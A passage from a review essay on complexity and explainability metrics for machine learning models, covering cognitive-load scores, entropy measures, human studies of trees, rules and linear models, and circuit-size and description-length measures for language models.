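No people took part in either example. Lalor and Guo inferred what the two groups know from the syllabuses of an American high-school equivalency exam and a mathematics test for graduate school admissions. They consider it an advantage that their method needs no user studies. They also suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, based on what people with a high-school education know. But without evidence from readers, a regulator would have no basis for choosing the maximum.

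The exponential function is also untested, and a different function can change which algorithm looks harder. An algorithm with three operations, each with a load of 3, scores 3e³, or about 60, while an algorithm with one operation with a load of 4 scores e⁴, or about 55. With a base of 4 instead of e, the scores would be 192 and 256, and the order would reverse. Lalor and Guo accept that other nonlinear functions could replace theirs.

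Like Wang and Shao's formula, the method scores the procedure and not what the model has learned, which is the main weakness of both for machine learning. For a reader who knows how to multiply matrices, Model B has three operations (find the weighted sum, add the constant and compare the result with zero) and scores e + 2e², or 17.5. Model C has six and scores e + 5e², or 39.7, whatever its weights. For a data scientist who knew the whole network as one familiar operation, the score would be 2.7, the lowest possible, even if she had no idea why the network declined a particular applicant.

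### Four properties

Lalor and Guo offer proofs that their measure has four properties.

*Universality* means that the method can score any algorithm for any group of users, though it doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate. This follows from a theorem that any algorithm can be built from three control structures: sequences, choices between branches, and repetition. If a group lacks a schema for some part of the algorithm, the analyst breaks that part down further, if necessary to the level of machine instructions.

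*Computability* means that a program can calculate the score from the algorithm and a list of known operations. The program has to find every part of the diagram that matches a known operation. This is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is NP-hard, so the calculation could be slow for large algorithms. Someone also has to find out which operations the users know, because no program can work that out from the algorithm.

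*Uniqueness* means that each algorithm has exactly one score for each group. The proof assumes that people always use the highest-level schemas they have. This is meant to leave only one way to group the steps, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose an algorithm has four steps in a row, and a reader knows steps 1 and 2, steps 2 and 3, and steps 3 and 4 as single operations, all at the same level. She could group the steps into two pairs, for a score of e + e², or 10.1. Or she could group only the middle two, leaving three operations and a score of e + 2e², or 17.5. Always choosing the lowest score would restore uniqueness, but readers might not group the steps that way.

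The formula does not always satisfy *monotonicity*, which means that if one group knows everything another group knows and more, the algorithm's score for the first group is no higher. The proof argues that extra knowledge reduces the number of operations and so must reduce the score, but the score also depends on how many earlier results feed into each operation. If an algorithm adds three earlier results, someone who adds two of them and then the third performs two operations, each with a load of 3, for a score of 2e³, or about 40. Someone who has also learned to add three numbers in one step performs one operation with a load of 4, so the extra knowledge raises the score to e⁴, or about 55.

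Even a corrected version would compare two groups only when one knows everything the other knows. A loan officer may know more about credit than a data scientist but less about matrices, so monotonicity doesn't determine which of them should have the lower score.

### Rules and user profiles

*A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (Sabbatini, 2026) proposes a more detailed score for models made of readable rules. The score combines the number of rules, the complexity of each rule, and the extra effort of reading rules in a fixed order. Four exponents adjust the score for each user.

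The structural cost of a simple condition is the square of the number of variables plus the cost of its constants. An ordinary number costs 1 and an interval costs 2, so "income is at least $30,000" costs 1² + 1 = 2. Joining conditions with "and" adds their costs. Joining them with "or" averages the costs but increases the branching factor, which is the number of alternatives that the reader has to consider. For a rule with structural cost C and branching factor B, the cost is

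W = C^γ_C × B^γ_B

and for a set of s rules, the total effort is

E = s^γ_s × (average W) × α^γ_α

The factor α is 1 if the reader can read the rules in any order. If the order matters, α is (s + 1)/2, because each rule applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. An exponent of 1 leaves a component unchanged. A higher exponent suits a user who finds that component difficult, and a lower one suits a user who tolerates it.

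With all the exponents set to 1, two of the loan models are easy to score. Model A, the two-question decision tree, can be written as one approval rule with two conditions and a default rule that declines everyone else. The approval rule scores 4 and the default rule scores 0, so the average is 2. Two rules in a fixed order make α 1.5, so the total effort is 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. If the bank instead declined applicants with low incomes in one rule and those with high debts in a second, and approved everyone else, the total would be 8. Model B has a single condition with five variables, five weights and a threshold, which scores 25 + 6 = 31. With a default rule, its total effort is 46.5.

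These scores rank Model A well ahead of Model B, as most readers would, and they reflect how the decisions are written. But most of Model B's score comes from squaring the number of variables, a choice Sabbatini does not calibrate against human effort. The formula cannot score Model C unless someone first translates the network into rules, and the score would then measure those rules rather than the network.

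Sabbatini tested the formula on six sets of rules for classifying iris flowers, most of them logically equivalent, and five imaginary users. Each user had exponents of 0.7, 1 or 1.3. These are some of the results, with lower scores meaning less effort:

| Rule set | Neutral user | Domain user | Domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules in order | 16.0 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Five rules in order, from a tree | 24.0 | 13.1 | 43.9 |
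| Three unordered rules, some requiring "m of n" conditions | 20.0 | 26.9 | 15.3 |

The domain user is a non-expert who prefers simple rules and tolerates a long list, while the expert prefers a short list and tolerates complicated rules. A different rule set is best for each of the three. Sabbatini wanted the formula to be able to express such differences, but this result follows from the chosen exponents and isn't evidence about real users.

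One published result also appears to contain an arithmetic error. For a user who dislikes branching, Sabbatini scores a list of rules with slanted boundaries at 14.83 and ranks it first. The formula gives 15.83, which would put it behind the simple ordered list, at 15.00.

It is also unclear how to compare scores between users. Taken literally, the scores in the table mean that the expert needs more than three times as much effort as the non-expert to understand the same five rules. The exponents seem to represent preference more than ability. Researchers would have to estimate them from real people's performance to make them represent ability, and Sabbatini leaves user studies to future work. The formula also omits overlaps and conflicts between rules, the total number of variables, and the precision of numbers, so a threshold of 1.7 adds as much to the score as one of 1.7348.

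### How evenly importance is spread

Two further measures apply to explanations that give each feature an importance score. They are based on entropy, a quantity from information theory that is low when one possibility dominates and high when all are equally likely. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ignore plus and minus signs and divide each feature's importance by the total, which gives shares p₁, …, p_d that add up to 1. The complexity of the explanation is then

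−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Two explanations with four features each can have very different entropies. If the shares in the first are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the large share contributes about 0.030 and each small one about 0.046, for a total of 0.168. If all four shares in the second are 0.25, the total is ln 4, or 1.386. Counting nonzero features would give 4 for both explanations, but the first has a much lower entropy because it has, in effect, about one feature. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.2 for the first explanation and 4 for the second.

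Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence*, apply the same formula to the weights of a linear model, including one that approximates a black box near a single case. They argue that counting parameters is not enough, since a linear model with six weights is easier to understand when two of them stand out than when all six are similar. They call their measure interpretation entropy and divide it by ln n, where n is the number of features, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The model with two prominent weights scores 0.12, and the one with six similar weights scores 1.

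Dividing by ln n makes models with different numbers of features hard to compare. A model with 1,000 equal weights scores 1, the same as the model with four. Without the division, the scores would be 6.91 and 1.39. Adding features that the model never uses also improves the score. If the first example had 96 more features, all with weights of zero, its score would fall from 0.12 to 0.04, although the explanation would be the same.

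Both measures need a separate check on faithfulness, because an explanation that attributes everything to one wrong feature has an entropy of 0. Bhatt and colleagues treat faithfulness, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and complexity as three separate criteria. They also show that combining explanations can produce a more complex one. If one method attributes a decision entirely to the first of two features and another entirely to the second, each explanation has an entropy of 0, but their average can have an entropy of ln 2, the maximum for two features.

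Mehdi and Tiwary instead combine entropy with unfaithfulness in one formula, which they compare to free energy in physics:

ζ = U + θS

Here S is the interpretation entropy and U is the unfaithfulness, which is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between the outputs of the linear model and the black box. The number θ sets how much faithfulness to give up for a simpler explanation. Their method builds explanations with one feature, two features and so on, and finds the range of θ for which each is best.

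Suppose explanations with one to four features have these values:

| Features | Unfaithfulness | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.7 |

Adding a second feature to the explanation lowers unfaithfulness by 0.25 and raises entropy by 0.4, which is worthwhile if θ is below 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Adding a third is worthwhile only if θ is below 0.2, and a fourth only if it is below 0.1. The explanation with two features is therefore best when θ is between 0.2 and 0.625, and the one with three is best when θ is between 0.1 and 0.2. Of these two intermediate explanations, the method chooses the one with two features because its range is wider.

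This avoids setting the weight by hand, and a small change in θ doesn't affect the result. But the width of the range depends on how the two quantities change as features are added, not on what a reader needs, so an applicant and an auditor would get the same explanation.

A scoring rule can have high entropy and still be simple. "One point for each of the four conditions you meet" has equal weights and therefore the maximum entropy for four features, but it is one of the easiest scoring rules to remember. Entropy also doesn't reflect whether a feature means anything to the reader. Miller's finding that chunks described the limits of memory better than bits did is another reason to be cautious about using entropy.

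### Relation to the software formula

None of these measures applies Wang and Shao's formula to machine learning. Islam and colleagues combine Miller's chunks with Molnar and colleagues' work on interactions. The two entropy measures come from information theory, and Sabbatini builds on research into rule-based models. Lalor and Guo start from control structures, but they cite McCabe's work on cyclomatic complexity, not Wang and Shao's.

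Lalor and Guo's score is still the most similar to Wang and Shao's. Both formulas multiply the score when conditions are nested, but by different amounts. Putting a block of code inside a condition doubles its weight in Wang and Shao's formula, while keeping one more condition in mind multiplies Lalor and Guo's score by about 2.7. A loop over a whole list triples the weight in Wang and Shao's formula and adds nothing in Lalor and Guo's. The experiments that Wang cites for his weights therefore cannot support Lalor and Guo's numbers, and are even less relevant to measures without control structures.

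## Do complexity scores predict how well people understand a model?

Researchers proposed most of the scores described so far without testing them on people. Separate experiments have given people models or explanations of differing complexity and measured how long they took, how often they correctly worked out the model's output, whether they noticed mistakes, and how they rated the model or explanation. People generally take longer with more complex models and find them harder. Complexity predicts less reliably whether they get the answer right, and there is little evidence that it predicts whether they notice a model's mistakes.

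### Time

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested decision trees on 69 people (students, data-mining researchers and other computing specialists), 52 of whom answered all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal and reptile, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. In the timed tasks, participants classified an animal, worked out which features would have to change to put it in another class, checked a statement against the tree, or looked for an unusual property within a class.

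Question depth, or how far down the tree a person must go to find the answer, had the strongest influence on how long people took. Piltaver and colleagues compared questions that differed by one step in depth, keeping the number of leaves and the number of branches at each split the same. In the classification task, the deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not on questions they could answer near the top of the tree.

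The same tree can therefore take more effort for one applicant than for another. Model A, the two-question decision tree, needs one question for a low-income application and two for any other. Piltaver and colleagues propose a score that multiplies each leaf's depth by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight is the share of applicants who end up at that leaf, the score is the average number of questions per applicant. The chain of ten questions and the full tree described earlier both have a depth of 10, but if each question in the chain decides half of the remaining applications, the average is about 2 for the chain and 10 for the full tree.

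Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied sets of rules. They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the correctness of a recommendation. The table gives the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly.

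| Change to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more item in each line's output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. A bank might define "low risk" as low debt and no late payments, then refer to "low risk" in several rules. New concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, but repetition did not have a significant effect in either. The effects of the two measures of length were significant only in the medical version according to the published p-values, although the paper's text reports significance for the food version.

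Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9, possibly because participants had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that did not apply. That would fit the finding about question depth. In both experiments, time would depend on how much of the model people had to read to answer the question, which a count taken from the whole model cannot measure.

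In the experiment by Lage and colleagues, people were faster when the rules spelled out each combination than when they used named concepts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This raises doubts about the chunk-based score of Islam and colleagues, which improves when a bank groups several features under one name. However, the names in the experiment were new to the participants, and familiar ones might well save time.

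Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, wanted a count that would work for different kinds of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input, including comparisons, arithmetic and reading values from memory. For a decision tree, their worked example implies three operations for each question plus two at the end, so Model A would take 5 or 8 operations. They asked 1,000 people online to work through a tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a check on basic addition and said they had tried their best.

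Participants took longer as the number of operations increased, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that this increase is not very surprising, because the instructions led participants through the calculation step by step.

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, used reading time to set the weights in a score. Their score is for additive models, which people usually see as one graph per feature. Research on how people read graphs suggests that they see a line as a single piece until it changes direction. A curve therefore counts as one visual chunk plus one for each turning point, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. The total cognitive load is proportional to

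chunks in curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

where a bar is a simpler way to show a feature whose effect is a straight line. Abdul and colleagues estimated α and β from the time people needed to read and memorise each kind of graphic. They then simplified some curves, replaced others with bars and dropped unimportant features. From simulations on four datasets and a study with 398 users, they concluded that such a mixture can reduce load without making the explanation less accurate, or make it more accurate without adding load.

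These weights have a better basis than weights an analyst chooses. But they reflect how long people take to read and remember a graph, and someone could remember a graph perfectly without being able to combine it with four others to predict a decision.

### Correct answers

Slack and colleagues also checked whether participants got the right output and whether they could then say what would happen if one input changed slightly. For the second question, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no spaces to work through the model again.

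| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Most researchers would expect this order of models. People did somewhat better than chance at running the neural network, but their score of 54% on changed inputs was not significantly better than guessing. Being able to carry out the calculation did not mean that they knew how changing the input would affect the output.

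The number of operations explains less of the difference in accuracy than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell for trees as the number rose, but there was no clear trend within the logistic regressions or within the networks. Every network needed more operations than any of the regressions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the kind of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts for regressions and networks may have been too narrow, or that some participants never understood the task.

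Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length, concepts or repetition on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on similar experiments, also found little effect. Piltaver and colleagues found that people tended to make more errors on deeper questions in every task except classification, but the differences were not statistically significant.

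These studies may have missed an effect of complexity on accuracy, for two reasons. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could make up for harder rules by taking longer, much as programmers seem to do with harder code. Some tasks were also too easy to reveal a difference. Participants in the tree study classified 97.6% of animals correctly, so accuracy could hardly vary with tree size. In the hardest task, finding an unusual property, they were right only 72.8% of the time.

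The kind of question had a clearer effect than the complexity of the rules. In all six experiments by Lage and colleagues, people were less accurate when asked what a change would do than when asked to predict a recommendation, and the difference was significant by a strict standard in five. A metric based only on the rules would give both tasks the same score.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants saw a linear model's price predictions for New York apartments. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments in the experiment, so the groups differed mainly in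 how they saw the model.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. This model is easy to apply because it just adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. People who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups, even worse than people who saw no weights.

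This result supports counting features, but only when people can see the model. It also shows a limit of any score computed from a model's function alone, such as interaction strength. The eight-feature model would get the same score whether or not people could see its weights, because its function was the same.

A model's layout can matter as well as its size. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a classifier. Piltaver and colleagues report that participants classified cases, checked statements against a classifier and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent, and that the results favoured decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. Model A could be written as such a table, with one entry for low incomes and two for higher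 incomes. The table would have as many entries as the tree has leaves, so counting them could not predict which format people would use more successfully. The participants were business students with no experience of any of the formats, and people who already work with trees might do better with trees.

### Fitting a formula to people's answers

Researchers can start with people's answers and look for the complexity score that fits them best, rather than choosing a score first and then testing it. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this with 1,000 randomly generated mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. In an online survey, 334 people each answered eight multiple-choice questions. Half the questions asked for the output of a formula or the shape of its graph, and half asked about its behaviour, such as whether it could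 ever be negative. Participants also said how confident they were.

Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structural counts and kept the 73 groups that had at least ten answers. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, scaled from 0 to 1. The linear formula that best predicted the result, as a percentage, was

79.1 − 0.2s − 0.5o − 3.4f − 4.5c

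Here, s is the total number of variables, constants and operations, o is the number of operations, f is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sine or square root, and c is the number of times one of those f operations is applied directly to another.

Adding 3 to a formula brings in one constant and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Taking the sine of the formula brings in only one operation but lowers the score by at least 4.1. The first change would be larger if we only counted parts. Like the results on new concepts, this suggests the type of complexity can matter more than the amount.

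The formula explained about half of the variation between groups it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.545). This is a good result for four simple counts, but it applies to averages, not individual readers, as in the experiments on program code. Because the score multiplies correctness by confidence, a 60 could mean that everyone was right but only moderately confident, or that 60% were right and all were certain.

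Applying the formula to larger models would be risky because the formulas in the survey had at most four variables. Model B's linear score has 5 variables, 6 constants and 10 operations, for which the formula gives 69.9. The same kind of model would get zero with about 44 features and a negative percentage with more, which is impossible here.

Virgolin and colleagues used their formula to guide a search for accurate, readable models. On 13 datasets, the models it found were usually at least as accurate as those from a search that minimised size. The researchers inspected the new models and judged them arguably easier to interpret, but did not test them on people.

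### Noticing a model's mistakes

Doctors and loan officers often need explanations because the model might be wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this situation with apartments that their model priced far too high. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula values it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

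In the first experiment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing the weights might have been expected to help them spot the problem. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The number of features did not appear to have a strong effect.

In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they were shown the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the disadvantage may have arisen because the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, or because people who could work out the model's price became anchored to it.

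The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction. Visible weights still made people worse at correcting the price, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain the effect. When a message pointed out the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms, people did about equally well whether the weights were visible or hidden. This supports the idea that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

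These results seriously weaken the case for using simulatability as the only test of a metric. People found the two-feature model with visible weights easiest to predict, but seeing the weights made them less likely to correct a large error. A bank that wants loan officers to find wrongly declined applications could choose the wrong display if it relied on a metric validated only by how well people predict the model's output. A warning about unusual applications might help more, even though it wouldn't change any complexity score.

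People also did not make better use of the simpler model on ordinary apartments. Most would have done better to accept its predictions than to adjust them, but people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested how well people choose the more accurate of two models using explanations that list important features. The number of features listed had no detectable effect, with an estimate of 0.02 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06 in the study's statistical model. The researchers contrast this with the finding that people predict a model's outputs more accurately when the model has fewer features. A short list may be easier to use for prediction without giving more evidence about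 whether the model is good.

### Ratings and preferences

Simple counts best predict how hard people say a model is. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to rate 11 decision trees and compared the average ratings with several measures.

| Measure of the tree | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Branches along each path, weighted by share of cases | 0.94 |
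| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.57 |
| Branches at each question | 0.17 |

With only 11 trees, the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little. But the number of leaves clearly predicted the ratings better than depth did, while question depth had the stronger effect on time. The best measure therefore depends on the outcome, even for a single kind of model. People consider the whole tree when they rate it, but may need only one path to answer a question.

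The average ratings also hide disagreements. Participants compared a tree with two branches at each question to a shallower tree with three. Many had a definite preference, but they were evenly divided over which tree was better, so no single score could match both groups.

In Lage and colleagues' experiments, people's difficulty ratings followed how long they took more closely than how accurate they were. People rated rules with more lines, longer outputs or more new concepts as harder. The researchers point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so they may have disliked slow tasks.

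*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) compared properties of additive models' graphs, such as the number of peaks and troughs, with the cognitive load that 57 participants perceived. The number of peaks and troughs is close to the count of turning points used by Abdul and colleagues. But perceived load is a rating, so a property could match it well without showing which graphs lead people to wrong predictions.

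People may find a more complex explanation more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules in four domains. The judgments showed no general preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in two of the domains.

Fürnkranz and colleagues define plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation, and comprehensibility by how few mistakes people make when they apply the model. A rule that approves everyone would be perfectly comprehensible, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of a lending decision. An applicant may also find the longer explanation "high debt, three late payments and a new account" more convincing than "high debt".

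The researchers relate this preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description as more probable than a more general one that covers it. If that is the cause, people may accept extra conditions that add nothing. The preference would then be a poor reason to lengthen an explanation, but it still means that plausibility ratings cannot validate a complexity score.

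People's confidence in a model's predictions can also differ from how closely they follow them. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple model's weights were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. They did not follow the predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

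### Experts and larger systems

Controlled experiments with online volunteers are a good way to test whether a particular kind of complexity matters when everything else stays the same. Some results also seem fairly general. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one of their two settings, and 19 of them clearly pointed the same way in both. But the two settings used parallel questions and the same kind of participant, so the results are weak evidence of how professionals would do.

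Piltaver and colleagues could compare experts with students directly. The gap depended on the task:

| Task | Experts correct | Students correct |
|---|---|---|
| Find the changes needed for another class | 96% | 83% |
| Find an unusual property | 89% | 64% |

The two groups did equally well at checking statements. A study of students alone could therefore be accurate for one task and misleading for another. Also, the experts specialized in data mining, whereas a loan officer's advantage is knowing what debt and late payments usually mean for a borrower.

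Experiments about aliens or unnamed variables are designed to exclude that kind of knowledge. Participants in the tree study preferred meaningful names to random ones by an average of 1.54 on a scale with a maximum of 3, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. By this measure, good names mattered almost as much as removing six leaves, but none of the complexity counts includes them.

Participant selection may also hide some of the harm that complexity does. The results leave out more than half of the people Lage and colleagues recruited, mostly for failing the practice questions. The remaining participants had already shown that they could use the rules, but a bank doesn't test applicants this way before giving them an explanation.

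All the models were small, with at most 11 leaves in one study's trees, ten main lines in another's rule sets and eight features in the linear models. Slack and colleagues report that people consistently failed on the largest networks, and suggest that models needing more than about 100 operations may be too much for most people. Model C, the small neural network, takes roughly 100 arithmetic steps even without counting memory access, so a network of about that size is already at the limit of what people can work through by hand. Beyond that limit, a higher count cannot predict much further decline in this ability, because people are already failing.

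For larger systems, people would need a post-hoc explanation, such as a short set of rules. The findings on length and new concepts may well apply to how easily they can use such rules. But in the experiments on rules, trees and apartment prices, people read or tried to predict either the model itself or a set of rules that the researchers treated as exact. Those experiments cannot show how well people would understand a large network from rules that are sometimes wrong about it.

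## Do complexity measures work for large language models?

Modern language models are far too large for a count of their parts to predict what people will understand. The openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters, and reading them at one per second would take more than 1,100 years.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs, therefore study parts of a network. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that match something recognisable, such as text inside quotation marks. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that carry out a task together. Four of their measures could be candidates for a metric of explainability: circuit size, description length, proof length, and how well a written explanation predicts a network's activity.

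### Circuit size

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make it easier to separate the circuit for one task from the rest of the network.

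Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, software searches for the smallest part of the network that can still do the task. It switches off the other parts by fixing their activity at its average over the training text. The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which roughly corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of 86%.

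The nodes of a circuit are mostly neurons and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the network's shared channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. If the circuits for the 20 tasks have e₁, e₂, …, e₂₀ edges, the score is their geometric mean:

circuit size = (e₁ × e₂ × … × e₂₀)^(1/20)

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Circuit size can therefore distinguish between models of equal performance, which is important for a metric of explainability. It can also fall as the parameter count rises. When Gao and colleagues enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller.

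However, a geometric mean is a strange summary of reading effort. Cutting one circuit from 10 edges to 5 improves the score as much as cutting another from 10,000 to 5,000, even though the first was already readable and the second is still too large to read.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the code so far and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough.

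The bracket circuit has only 4 edges after Gao and colleagues merged some redundant parts by hand. This is fewer than the string circuit has, although they describe the bracket task as more complex and were less sure of their explanation of it. Counting all the connections between a circuit's main parts and the rest of the network reverses the order. The string circuit has 41 such edges and the bracket circuit has 283, plus another 1,217 from parts that the simplified account leaves out.

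Predicting the network's mistakes gave better evidence of understanding. If the network averages over all the code so far, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the network close the list with one bracket instead of two. The full network made this mistake, and so did dense networks of similar ability. This resembles a simulatability test on new inputs, but the researchers made the predictions themselves, after spending about a day on each of three circuits they chose because they looked simple. They did not test whether other people understand smaller circuits better, and they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

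Such tests are rare in explainability research generally. Moshkovitz and colleagues classed 19% of the papers in their survey as mechanistic interpretability. They mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, not research meant to advance the science of networks. That is fair to the research, but anyone who wanted to use circuit size as a metric of explainability would need to run such tests.

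The score also depends on the pruning software, which often leaves in nodes that the task doesn't need, so its result is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit. As with deletion tests, a different replacement value for the switched-off parts could change the result. The score depends on the choice of units too. Gao and colleagues mention earlier circuits, built from learned features instead of neurons, that needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Nobody can tell from those numbers alone whether the earlier models were harder to explain.

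Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable systems. They also tried training a sparse model to stand in for an existing dense one, with bridges that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. A second test had a weaker effect. Even if the bridges worked perfectly, the circuit size would describe the sparse model rather than the dense one.

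*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The percentage of weights with an explanation would still be a misleading metric, because weights of zero need no explanation. One of the sparsest models would score about 99.9% even if none of its nonzero weights had been explained.

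### Description length

A single neuron in a dense model often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Many of them therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They usually judge the autoencoder by its sparsity, meaning how few features are active at once, and by how accurately those features reproduce the original activity.

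Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that sparsity is the wrong target because it favours extremely large dictionaries. They treat the features as a compressed message from which a receiver could approximately rebuild the network's activity, and look for messages that are both short and accurate. In a simple code, the length of a message is

length = k × (log₂ N + b)

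where k is the number of active features, N is the size of the dictionary and b is the number of bits used for each feature's strength. Suppose b is 8 and two dictionaries reproduce the activity equally well.

| Features in dictionary | Active features | Bits per active feature | Message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 20 | 18 | 360 bits |
| 1,048,576 | 15 | 28 | 420 bits |

The larger dictionary scores better on sparsity but worse on code length. That length excludes the dictionary itself, and including the dictionary would make the larger one score even worse.

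Ayonrinde and Pearce tested their approach on images of handwritten digits. Features for substantial line segments did better than features for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This fits how people might describe a digit, but digits are a much easier case than language models, whose features nobody can check by looking at a picture.

They also require "independent additivity", which means a reader can understand each feature separately. Without it, someone looking at 20 active features might also have to consider how the features in each of the 190 pairs interact. Molnar and colleagues measured interaction strength for a similar reason.

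Bits are a promising unit for a unified metric because they can encode any network's activity. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the length of this encoding can be computed once someone has fixed a dictionary. But the length depends on the dictionary, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. If one model's activity has a shorter encoding than another's, the model may be simpler, or the autoencoder that learned its dictionary may be better trained.

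In practice, dictionaries do vary. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's introduction to the field, reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. A message of 20 features is only as understandable as their labels, and its length does not depend on whether the labels are right.

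A description of a network's activity also leaves out how the network produces it. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to describe the computation by writing the network's weights as a sum of simpler components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ

Gao and colleagues mention two parameter decomposition methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic, which are designed to make each output depend on only a few components. If they succeeded, an explanation of one output could leave out most of the network. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* leaves finding understandable components of this kind in dense models to future work.

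### Proof length

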